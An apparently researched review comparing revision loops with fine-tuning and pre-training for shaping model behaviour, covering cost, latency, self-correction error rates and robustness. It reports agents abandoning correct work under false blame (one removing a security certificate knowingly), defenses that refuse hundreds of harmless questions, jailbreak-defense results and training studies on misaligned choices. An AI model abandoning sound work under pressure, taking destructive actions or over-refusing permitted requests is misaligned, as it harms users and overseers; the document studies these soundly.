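Using all four rounds instead of the best fixed number raised computing by more than half and success by less than one percentage point. The controller nearly matched the success of four rounds with about half the computing. That figure leaves out the computing Liang and Kawaguchi used to generate the full sets of revisions for training it, so the controller also has to be used on enough questions before it saves computing overall.

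A developer should also consider how else to use the same amount of computing. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven model calls, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent attempts. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling did better than Self-Refine when both used the same number of tokens. But voting works only when answers can match exactly, so this result is little evidence about tasks like writing letters or giving advice.

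### What Aligner's savings leave out

Ji and colleagues report that aligning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the training resources of their 7B corrector, and RLHF takes 22.5 times. For a 7B model the figures are only 1.125 and 2.25, so most of the saving comes from training a small model instead of a large one. The team calculated these ratios from the number of parameters in training, not from measured time or electricity, which is why each ratio is exactly ten times larger for the 70B model.

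The figures also exclude the work of writing the corrections and the computation needed to run the corrector on every answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the added computation as a limitation of the method. But in their tests, one trained corrector revised answers from eleven models, while DPO would have needed a separate training run for each. A company with many models may therefore save more on training than the headline figure suggests.

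### Data, storage and the cost of a new policy

Revision can still require labelled data. TPO needs a reward model, and someone has to collect preference data to train it. Li and colleagues used an existing reward model, so their figure of 9.3 PFLOPs does not include this work. A loop that relies on written principles needs no labelled examples, though its developer should still collect some to test whether the principles work.

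If the standard is a paragraph in the critic's prompt, the developer can change the policy by editing that paragraph, and the edit takes effect with the next answer. If a reward model or corrector supplies the standard, the developer may need to collect new comparisons or corrections and train that model again, although it is usually smaller than the model that answers.

Retraining isn't always a large undertaking, either. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model with DPO, making six passes over 20,000 examples on four H800 graphics processors. Full training took five hours and LoRA took about two and a half, but LoRA was less effective. Across four sets of harmful questions, the LoRA model gave unsafe answers to between 38% and 66%, compared with 21% to 33% after full training. For a model of this size, the staff time to collect data and check the result could well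 cost more than the computing.

Storage matters most when many customers want different behaviour. A 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand fully fine-tuned versions would need 140 terabytes. LoRA needs much less because it stores only a small set of added weights for each customer. A thousand critique prompts would fit on any laptop, but the revision loop needs more memory while it runs, since an 8B reward model adds about 16 gigabytes and the critic has to process longer texts.

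### Waiting time

The delay a revision loop adds isn't always proportional to the computing it uses, because some steps can run in parallel and others can't. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) measured the delay for methods that revise documents written in conversation. The time taken by repeated reflection grew roughly in proportion to the number of model calls. Sampling several revisions in parallel took less than 1.5 times as long as the paper's baseline, even with more samples. A method that selects among revisions took two to three times as long as the baseline with GPT models and 3.3 to 6 times as long with Qwen models, which reasoned at greater length.

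Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the delays caused by several safety methods that don't change the model's weights. Their own method, AlignBeam, mixes in a safer model's predictions for the first few tokens. By default, it completes three candidate answers and has a judge pick one.

| Method | Time per answer, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|
| AlignBeam, one candidate | about 2 |
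| Starting the answer with fixed safe wording | 2.4–3.2 |
| RAIN, which rewinds after a poor self-evaluation | 3.8–4.4 |
| Filtering responses with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 3.9–5.5 |
| AlignBeam, three candidates | 4.6–6.6 |
| Proxy tuning, which combines several models' scores | 4.9–5.4 |

AlignBeam with three candidates raised the average time for an 8B Llama model from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. None of these methods writes an instruction and revises a draft, so the table only indicates the delays that developers of such systems already accept. A revision loop with several rounds would probably be as slow as the slowest of these methods, or slower.

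The delay also depends on how busy the hardware is. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed a method that steers a model's internal states while it writes. With a batch setting of 1, processing 1,000 prompts took 124 minutes with steering and 51 without, an overhead of 142%. At a setting of 10, the times were 12.4 and 10.6 minutes, an overhead of 18%. Published slowdowns therefore don't transfer well from a laboratory machine to a commercial server, where other users' requests compete for the same capacity.

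It is less clear how much time the reward model adds. *DARC* (2026) found that generating candidates with an 8B model took at least 96.5% of the total time, so scoring took at most 3.5%. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), generating 64 candidates took 0.65 seconds for short answers and about 11 seconds for long ones, and scoring them with an 8B reward model took as long as generating them. The reward models in the second paper ran on slower software than the generator, which explains part of the difference.

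### Why the answer can't be streamed

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, but the user starts reading almost at once and may never notice the wait. A revision loop has to hold the draft back, because the critic can't evaluate an unfinished answer and the system may replace any part of it.

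With one critique of 200 tokens, the first word of the revised answer would appear after 14 seconds. The system could stream the rewrite from then on if it had already decided to return it. TPO can't stream its answer, because it picks which one to return only after the last round. At this speed, its seven successive stages would take about 46 seconds, plus time for scoring, before any of the answer appeared.

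A developer could show the draft and replace it later, but the user might already have read or acted on a mistake in it, which defeats the purpose of revising a harmful answer. Stream Aligner corrects one sentence at a time, so the system can release each sentence once it passes the corrector's check, but the corrector never checks the answer as a whole.

The wait matters less than it did when every chatbot answered immediately, because users of reasoning models already wait while the model thinks, and users don't sit waiting for an agent that works overnight. In a voice conversation, however, 14 seconds of silence would be far too long.

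### Developers who can't train the model

The break-even volume matters only if the developer can choose between the two approaches. A company that rents a closed model through an interface can't change its weights, however many answers it needs. Some providers have offered to train a private version of the model on examples that customers upload, but this option is becoming less available. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it would restrict customers' ability to start fine-tuning jobs themselves. According to an email quoted in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

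That last condition adds a cost to training that PFLOPs don't measure. When a provider retires a base model, the customer also loses the fine-tuned version and has to pay to train another model, if any provider offers fine-tuning. A developer can move a revision loop to a new model without changing the prompts, but has to test them again.

A small team with access to a model's weights may still lack the machines or staff to train it, because training a 70B model takes far more memory than running it. Teams that can train can also use the loop for a while and then train the model on the revised answers, so that they stop paying for each revision. Customers of a closed model that doesn't offer fine-tuning can only improve their prompts, revise the answers or switch to an open-weight model they can train.

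## When revision makes an answer worse

Whether a revision loop improves answers overall depends on how many drafts were right before revision, how often the loop fixes a bad draft, and how often it makes a good one worse.

### Repair rate and harm rate

The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong drafts that revision puts right. The harm rate $h$ is the share of right drafts that it spoils. If a share $a$ of the drafts are right, revision changes accuracy by

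$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

The same revision loop can improve a weak model's accuracy and reduce a strong one's, because the strong model has fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to spoil. Suppose a loop repairs half of all wrong drafts ($r=0.5$) and spoils a tenth of the right ones ($h=0.1$). If the model is right 60% of the time, the loop repairs 20 drafts in every hundred and spoils 6, a gain of 14 points. If the model is right 95% of the time, the loop repairs 2.5 drafts in every hundred and spoils 9.5, a loss of 7 points.

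Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the accuracy above which the loop does damage:

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

In this example it is 83%. If the two rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move every model towards that figure. The weaker model would go from 60% to 74% and then 80%, and the stronger one from 95% to 88% and then 85%. The rates probably change, since errors that survive one round are likely to be harder to fix.

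### Models that correct their own reasoning

Huang and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to find and fix errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback, and accuracy tended to fall. Researchers call this kind of revision intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the gains in earlier papers depended on access to the correct answers. A system that uses the answer key to revise only wrong drafts has a harm rate of zero, but no deployed system can count on a rate that low.

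The models of 2023 are out of date, but newer studies measure both rates. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Each model answered a question, then reread and revised its answer. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

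The table gives Zhang's rates for six combinations, with the break-even accuracy $a^*$ that follows from them.

| Model and task | Drafts right | Repair rate | Harm rate | Net change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 | 92% |
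| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

Revision repaired the same share of wrong answers for both Llama models. It spoilt a much smaller share of the larger model's right answers, but that model still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to repair. The smaller model gained 25.5 points even though revision spoilt 19.1% of its right answers. It would have lost about 14 points at the same rates if its starting accuracy had been 90%.

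The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low, though. Qwen2.5-72B also starts at only 41% on these arithmetic problems, while Phi-4-reasoning starts at 95%. Some of Zhang's prompts ask directly for a final answer, so the revision may have been the first time some models could work through the problem.

Stav and colleagues tested five models on several kinds of task and found the most consistent gains where a model can check its answer against explicit constraints. The clearest case is SAT, where the model must find values that make a logical formula true. A proposed solution is easy to check, even when finding one is very hard. All five models improved, with Mistral Large rising from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, revision made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1% of SAT problems.

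On the other reasoning tests, the models changed their answers much more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 at first answered 11% of a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions correctly. Revision made the answers to 8.5% of the questions wrong and corrected the answers to another 11%, so accuracy rose slightly to 13.5%. Revision therefore spoilt 77% of the answers that were right at first, and a harm rate that high looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

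SAT used a two-step procedure, while the other reasoning tests added a separate written critique, so checkability may not be the only reason for the contrast. But a comparison within one benchmark also suggests that checkability matters. Two language models rated how easy it was to verify answers to each of its sub-tasks, and the gain from revision tended to be larger on sub-tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

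### When the gain is repaired formatting

Automatic scoring software has to find the final answer in a page of text, and it marks the answer wrong if it can't. A second attempt that states the same correct answer more clearly can therefore count as a repair, and one that runs out of space before stating the answer counts as harm.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated these effects by measuring the change in accuracy on questions where the software could read both answers, and attributing the rest of the change to formatting. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the gain was only 0.8 points on questions with two readable answers.

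That calculation leaves out questions where the model may have changed its answer as well as fixing its format. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of both attempts and forced the model to finish each with a valid option letter. The gain was then 5.3 points, so well over half of the original gain evidently came from formatting. It is unclear how much of the rest reflects better reasoning.

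Formatting can also make revision look harmful. With prompts that often left the answer cut off, a 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on MMLU when it revised its answers, but with better prompts it gained 8.0. Changes to readable answers contributed +0.4 points in the first case and −2.3 in the second, so both the apparent loss and the apparent gain came mostly from formatting.

Once Chen and colleagues set formatting aside, most of the models with 4 billion parameters or more hardly changed their answers. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed theirs far more, and in five of six tests the revisions made their results worse by a net 2 to 5 points. These models made plenty of errors but couldn't repair them. Weak models benefit from revision only if they can recognise and fix a mistake, which the simple example with fixed rates doesn't show.

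### Telling a model to find fault

Asking a model what is wrong with a draft implies that the draft contains an error. To test how much the wording matters, Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ drafts with five different revision instructions. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while forceful encouragement to switch answers led models to change more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

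Code review shows a similar effect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six models to judge short programs, giving either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. Judged by labels that Farrag had checked against the written requirements, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Some of the proposed fixes broke correct code.

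The same request also produced working fixes for most of the faulty programs. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, Farrag estimates that asking for explanations and fixes adds about two false alarms and yields 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. The request is worthwhile in that case, but if only one program in 100 were faulty, the same rates would give about two extra false alarms and one working fix.

A rigid critique format can lead a model to look for the wrong faults. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, made Qwen3-8B assign each failed answer to one of five categories of error before trying again. The model's first diagnosis was a formatting mismatch in 96 of 100 cases. Its accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when it reflected in free text. The test favoured free text somewhat, because Zhou had picked 55 of the 100 questions from those that the free-text version eventually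 solved.

When no answer is clearly right, a model may replace whatever it wrote first. Stav and colleagues tested five models on Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

The damage can be greater when the criticism simply asserts that the work is at fault. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 recent models finished, correct work in a software environment, then a message blaming it for some later problem. The models could not check the claim, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. The worst performer, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged the work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged it after finding evidence that supported the work. One agent removed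 a security certificate after recognising that this would cut off secure access to a website.

These agents faced accusations, and many also faced added pressure such as appeals to authority or urgency, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary critique does harm. But they show that a model can abandon a correct draft even when it can explain why the draft is right.

### Values and safety

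The formula works for any standard that divides answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Researchers can check arithmetic against an answer key, but they need a human or model to judge tact or harmlessness, and the judge's mistakes distort both rates.

Suppose 95% of drafts are acceptable and revision only rewords them. A judge who gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random, independently for each version, will record a repair rate of 50% and a harm rate of about 5%, although no answer has become better or worse. The repair rate is so high because half of the drafts this judge rejects are good, and nearly all of those pass the second time. The false repairs and false harms cancel out, so the net change is correctly recorded as zero. For values, the net change may therefore be more reliable than either rate, though a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, will distort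 it too.

Ji and colleagues report only net figures for the Aligner tests. In the comparison with prompted self-critique described earlier, Beaver-7B's rewrites of its own answers gained in helpfulness but had a net loss of 11.6% in harmlessness. Beaver had already been trained for safety, so it may have had few unsafe answers left to repair. But that can't fully explain the loss, because revision under written principles made the same model's answers more harmless.

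The trained corrector also had mixed effects. On HarmfulQA, the 7B corrector made Llama2-7B-Chat's answers 22.1% more harmless but 5.7% less helpful. For Llama2-70B-Chat, harmlessness rose by 4.1% and helpfulness fell by 6.6%. Whether such a rewrite is an improvement depends on how much one values harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, come closest to testing how the starting point affects safety. Their system rewrites chatbot answers to teenagers, and they count an answer as a failure if it is unsafe or refuses to engage. They tested four models on 513 prompts, most about risky topics. The table shows the approximate share of acceptable answers before and after the system rewrote every draft.

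| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 93% |

GPT-OSS-20B had almost no drafts that needed repair, and its answers got worse after revision, as the formula predicts. But Llama's answers also got worse, even though it started from nearly the same point as Qwen, mainly because it refused more often after rewriting. Predicting the result for a model therefore requires its repair and harm rates as well as its share of acceptable drafts.

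Revision can help much more when users attack a model, because unsafe drafts can then be common. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) tested a model that can read images and that its developers had trained to reflect on its answers. The paper reports that under one kind of attack, reflection raised the share of safe answers from below 40% to above 90%, which implies a repair rate of at least 83%. The test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure how often the same reflection would spoil an answer to a harmless question.

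Moral judgement is closer to having an answer key, because datasets record what most people consider acceptable. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compared ten ways of prompting four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from the study's worst result to its best, a self-correction prompt scored 0.14 for moral judgement, while a plain question scored 0.85. In one item, somebody puts sugar in a woman's coffee. This is labelled acceptable in the dataset, but the self-correction prompt produced the wrong answer.

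The same prompt scored higher than the plain question, 0.50 to 0.36, on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Thomas and colleagues tested only one self-correction template, on as few as 50 examples for some models. They also used software to extract each verdict from the text, the step where Chen and colleagues found many spurious changes. Still, the result fits the evidence from reasoning. On a second look, a model can become usefully cautious about a dangerous request, but it can also find fault with something harmless.

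### Revising only when there is reason to

A developer can avoid some of the harm by revising only drafts that look wrong. Suppose a signal, such as low confidence, triggers revision for a share $t_w$ of wrong drafts and a share $t_r$ of right ones. If the repair and harm rates are the same for the drafts it selects, the net change becomes

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,t_w\,r - a\,t_r\,h$$

which is positive when

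$$\frac{t_w}{t_r} > \frac{a\,h}{(1-a)\,r}$$

For the model that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 3.8, so the signal has to flag wrong drafts at nearly four times the rate it flags right ones. A signal that flags 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones would turn the loss of 7 points into a gain of about half a point, though even a perfect signal could gain only 2.5 points.

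Zhang trained classifiers to decide which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the format was right. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, whereas selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang also could not confirm that every classifier's test data were separate from the data used to choose its settings, so the gains from selective revision may be somewhat inflated.

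Chen and colleagues found little to gain from choosing which answers to revise on the models they tested. The smallest models' confidence predicted their errors too poorly to guide the choice. The larger models had better signals, but even perfect selection would have added at most 3.6 points, at the top of the confidence intervals, over the better of always revising and never revising. Only one of 25 combinations looked promising, and the rule they had fixed in advance gained half a point there.

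Outside checks are a better trigger for revision where they exist, but a check that reports only failure can still lead to damage. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes coding agents that were told verification had failed only when it really had, and were given no further detail. They fixed a third to a half of their misses in one round, but the rate at which they broke things that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

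More specific checks can do much better. The system in *PaperAnchor* (2026) recomputes the numbers in a research paper while an agent edits it, and reports any that don't match. The agents corrected 137 of 138 planted errors and didn't make any correct number wrong. However, wrong numbers are unusually easy to locate.

Another remedy is to have the model record what it has verified before it reads any criticism. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had Gemini models list their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence. The rate at which mistaken criticism made them reverse correct reviews of code changes fell from 28.4% to zero for the weakest of the five models and from 8.9% to zero for the strongest. Writing the list after reading the criticism helped very little, and telling models to stand firm made them reject valid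 corrections too. The criticism in these tests came from users, but a drafting model could also write such a list before it receives a critique.

The last safeguard is to produce the revision but keep the draft if the revision scores lower, as TPO does with its pool of answers. This saves no computing, because the model still writes every revision. If the scorer picks the better version with the same probability $q$ whether the revision repaired the draft or spoilt it, the 95% model gains only when $q/(1-q)$ exceeds 3.8, which means $q$ above 79%. The 60% model would gain 7 points even if the choice between draft and revision were random. A strong model therefore needs a fairly accurate scorer, and its drafts and revisions may be the hardest to tell apart.

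## Which kinds of failure each approach withstands

A system that behaves well in tests can fail in use for different reasons. A user may word a request to get around its rules. A developer may fine-tune the model again for another purpose. Someone may run the model's weights without the revision loop. Users may bring up subjects or use languages that the developer never tested. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may do something that nobody can reverse. People use "robust" to describe a system that withstands any of these failures, but a system can withstand one and not another.

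| Source of failure | Revision loop | Fine-tuning | Continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Gives a second chance to catch a bad answer, but the same attack can mislead the critic | Helps, though some attacks still succeed | Little direct evidence |
| Later fine-tuning | Little effect if the critic is a separate model | Often weakens the behaviour | Effects can last, but a few conflicting examples can reverse them |
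| Use of the weights without the loop | No protection | Behaviour stays until someone trains it away | The same |
| Unfamiliar subjects | Depends on what the critic knows | Depends on the examples | General tendencies carry over better than exact rules |
| Irreversible actions | Works only if review comes before the action | Changes the first choice of action | The same, with mixed results |

### Hostile input

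*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) claims, as researchers often do, that methods that leave the weights unchanged are easier to attack. This is plausible, since training affects the response to every request, while an added check covers only the problems it is designed to detect. However, the paper's experiments don't test the claim, because they compare fine-tuning methods only with one another. They also show that many attacks still succeed after training. Supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model cut the success rate of one type of attack from 31% to 15%, but that of the most effective type only from 47% to 42%.

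Broader training may hold up better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and report that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

A small test by Pan and colleagues is some evidence against the common claim. They added one protective method at a time to Llama2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, then gave the model 456 openly harmful requests, 500 adversarial ones and 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA.

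| Method | Pan and colleagues' class | Safe on harmful requests | Safe under attack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 99.8 | 37.6 | 5.1 |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| URIAL | Before decoding | 99.3 | 66.6 | 15.9 |
| SCANS | During decoding | 99.3 | 97.8 | 0.8 |
| RA-LLM | After decoding | 100.0 | 98.0 | 36.1 |

With no added method, the model gave unsafe answers to 312 of the 500 attacks. SafeDecoding reduced this to 27, and RA-LLM reduced it to 10.

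But the test covers one old model, and neither method closely represents the approaches compared here. RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the request to break up the wording an attack depends on, then checks the result, without writing an instruction or revising an answer. SafeDecoding, the "trained" method, differs from ordinary fine-tuning because it works by making safe continuations more likely during decoding, which is why Xu and colleagues list it among inference-time defences. The result is a good reason to doubt that methods added after training are always weaker, but it is not evidence about revision by instruction.

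### The price in refusals

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is an important kind of failure. The model refused 38 of the 753 harmless questions by default, 272 with RA-LLM and 410 with SafeDecoding. Pan and colleagues counted refusals by looking for keywords, which may overstate the problem, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and a correct answer may well contain a phrase like "I cannot confirm that".

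Most services receive far more harmless requests than attacks. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the rates in the table held, in a million requests RA-LLM would prevent about 600 unsafe answers and refuse about 310,000 more harmless questions than the model does by default. SCANS would prevent nearly as many unsafe answers and refuse about 42,000 fewer harmless questions than the default. But SCANS adjusts the model's internal states, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

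Revision by instruction could in principle avoid much of this, because a critic can generate an instruction to remove one dangerous detail and leave the rest of the answer in place. However, in An and colleagues' tests on answers to teenagers, Llama-3.1-8B refused more often after rewriting.

Training doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and varied when this material entered the training data. The earlier it entered, the more often the finished model complied with harmless requests.

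### When the drafter and the critic share a blind spot

A critic has an advantage against disguised attacks because it can check the answer itself. A request may look like part of a novel while the answer is plainly a set of dangerous instructions. But the critic usually reads the request too, so the wording that misled the drafting model can also mislead the critic. Withholding the request would avoid this, but would make it harder to judge whether the answer is useful.

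The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs, since it may misjudge the draft for the same reason that it wrote it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

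$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors coincide completely, 20% get past both, because the second model catches none of the false claims that the first accepts.

Using a critic from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, but the rate of false agreement was only slightly lower between families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, false agreement was slightly higher between families.

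By the formula, when both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the critic's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. A developer should therefore usually choose a more accurate critic over one whose errors are less correlated with the model's. However, Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's answer.

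More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

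Whether a model corrects its own mistake depends partly on where the mistake appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in either the model's own turn or the user's message. When the error was in their own turn, fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4% less likely. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap in the open models.

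A revision loop can avoid this problem by presenting the draft as somebody else's text, but that won't help when the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the error. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These tests covered mathematics, logic and facts, so the rates could be quite different for harmful content.

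### Later fine-tuning

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well, for example to add a skill, and customers may tune it on company data. This later training can weaken the earlier safety training, even when the new examples are harmless. A revision loop with a separate critic largely avoids this problem, because tuning the drafting model changes neither the critic's weights nor its prompt. If the drafting model critiques its own drafts, the tuning may weaken the criticism too.

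*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes the fragility of fine-tuning to pre-training. It compares copies of a model saved at successive points in one pass of supervised fine-tuning. With every model and dataset, training later copies back towards earlier ones gave a lower loss than training earlier copies towards later ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the theory that further tuning tends to return a model to its pre-trained behaviour because pre-training data vastly outnumber alignment examples. Models with more alignment training start out better but deteriorate faster.

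If so, behaviour that a model learns from documents during pre-training should last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third was trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The fourth had the same mix, except that the AI systems in its synthetic documents behaved badly. The models were then asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. On questions covering the same scenarios as the synthetic documents, the model trained on ordinary data alone chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good behaviour.

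All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Afterward, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples stayed at 9%. The gap between the two models had shrunk only from 36 points to 25.

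This was a fairly gentle test of persistence, because the two stages of training hardly conflicted and there was no reinforcement learning. The safety examples in the later training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, while the documents concerned deception and power-seeking. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, which simple persistence can't explain. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Training on the documents didn't prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data.

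Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a much less durable effect. Midtraining is continued pre-training that normally happens before fine-tuning, but they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. A language model graded the two models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare across 30 runs.

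| Ordinary tuning afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of documents was gone after 5,000 examples, even though the comparison favoured them by supplying 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, against only 0.19 million for the answers. But the last row doesn't prove that the documents had no lasting effect. The other copy's score rose during the unrelated tuning, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions. In a separate comparison, models trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion towards people after tuning than models trained on documents about urban density.

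Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain why their result differs from *Alignment Pretraining*, which started with base models. The amount of text could also matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the documents only at the end of training resulted in 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Even the late version used 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about a hundred times as much as the animal study.

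In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation, that the outcome depends on whether later examples conflict with the documents. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both policies gave the same answer. When the two policies later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced that rate to 13%.

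The later training method also mattered. Training a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning followed, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written reasoning followed. Most conditions had a single training run, in a deliberately simple world.

Results from the large developers are mixed, according to Baines and colleagues' summary. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, while *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that they could persist through reinforcement learning. Choosing when to introduce safety material in pre-training may help models stay safe after harmless fine-tuning. In tests by Sam and colleagues, models trained on such material from a fifth of the way through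 pre-training were among the safest after one pass over school maths problems.

### Running the weights without the loop

A revision loop is software around a model, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it and get unrevised drafts. This rules out revision as a safeguard for open-weight models or stolen weights. Trained behaviour comes with the weights, although whoever holds them can try to train it away. The 164 examples in the charter experiment suggest that this may sometimes take little data.

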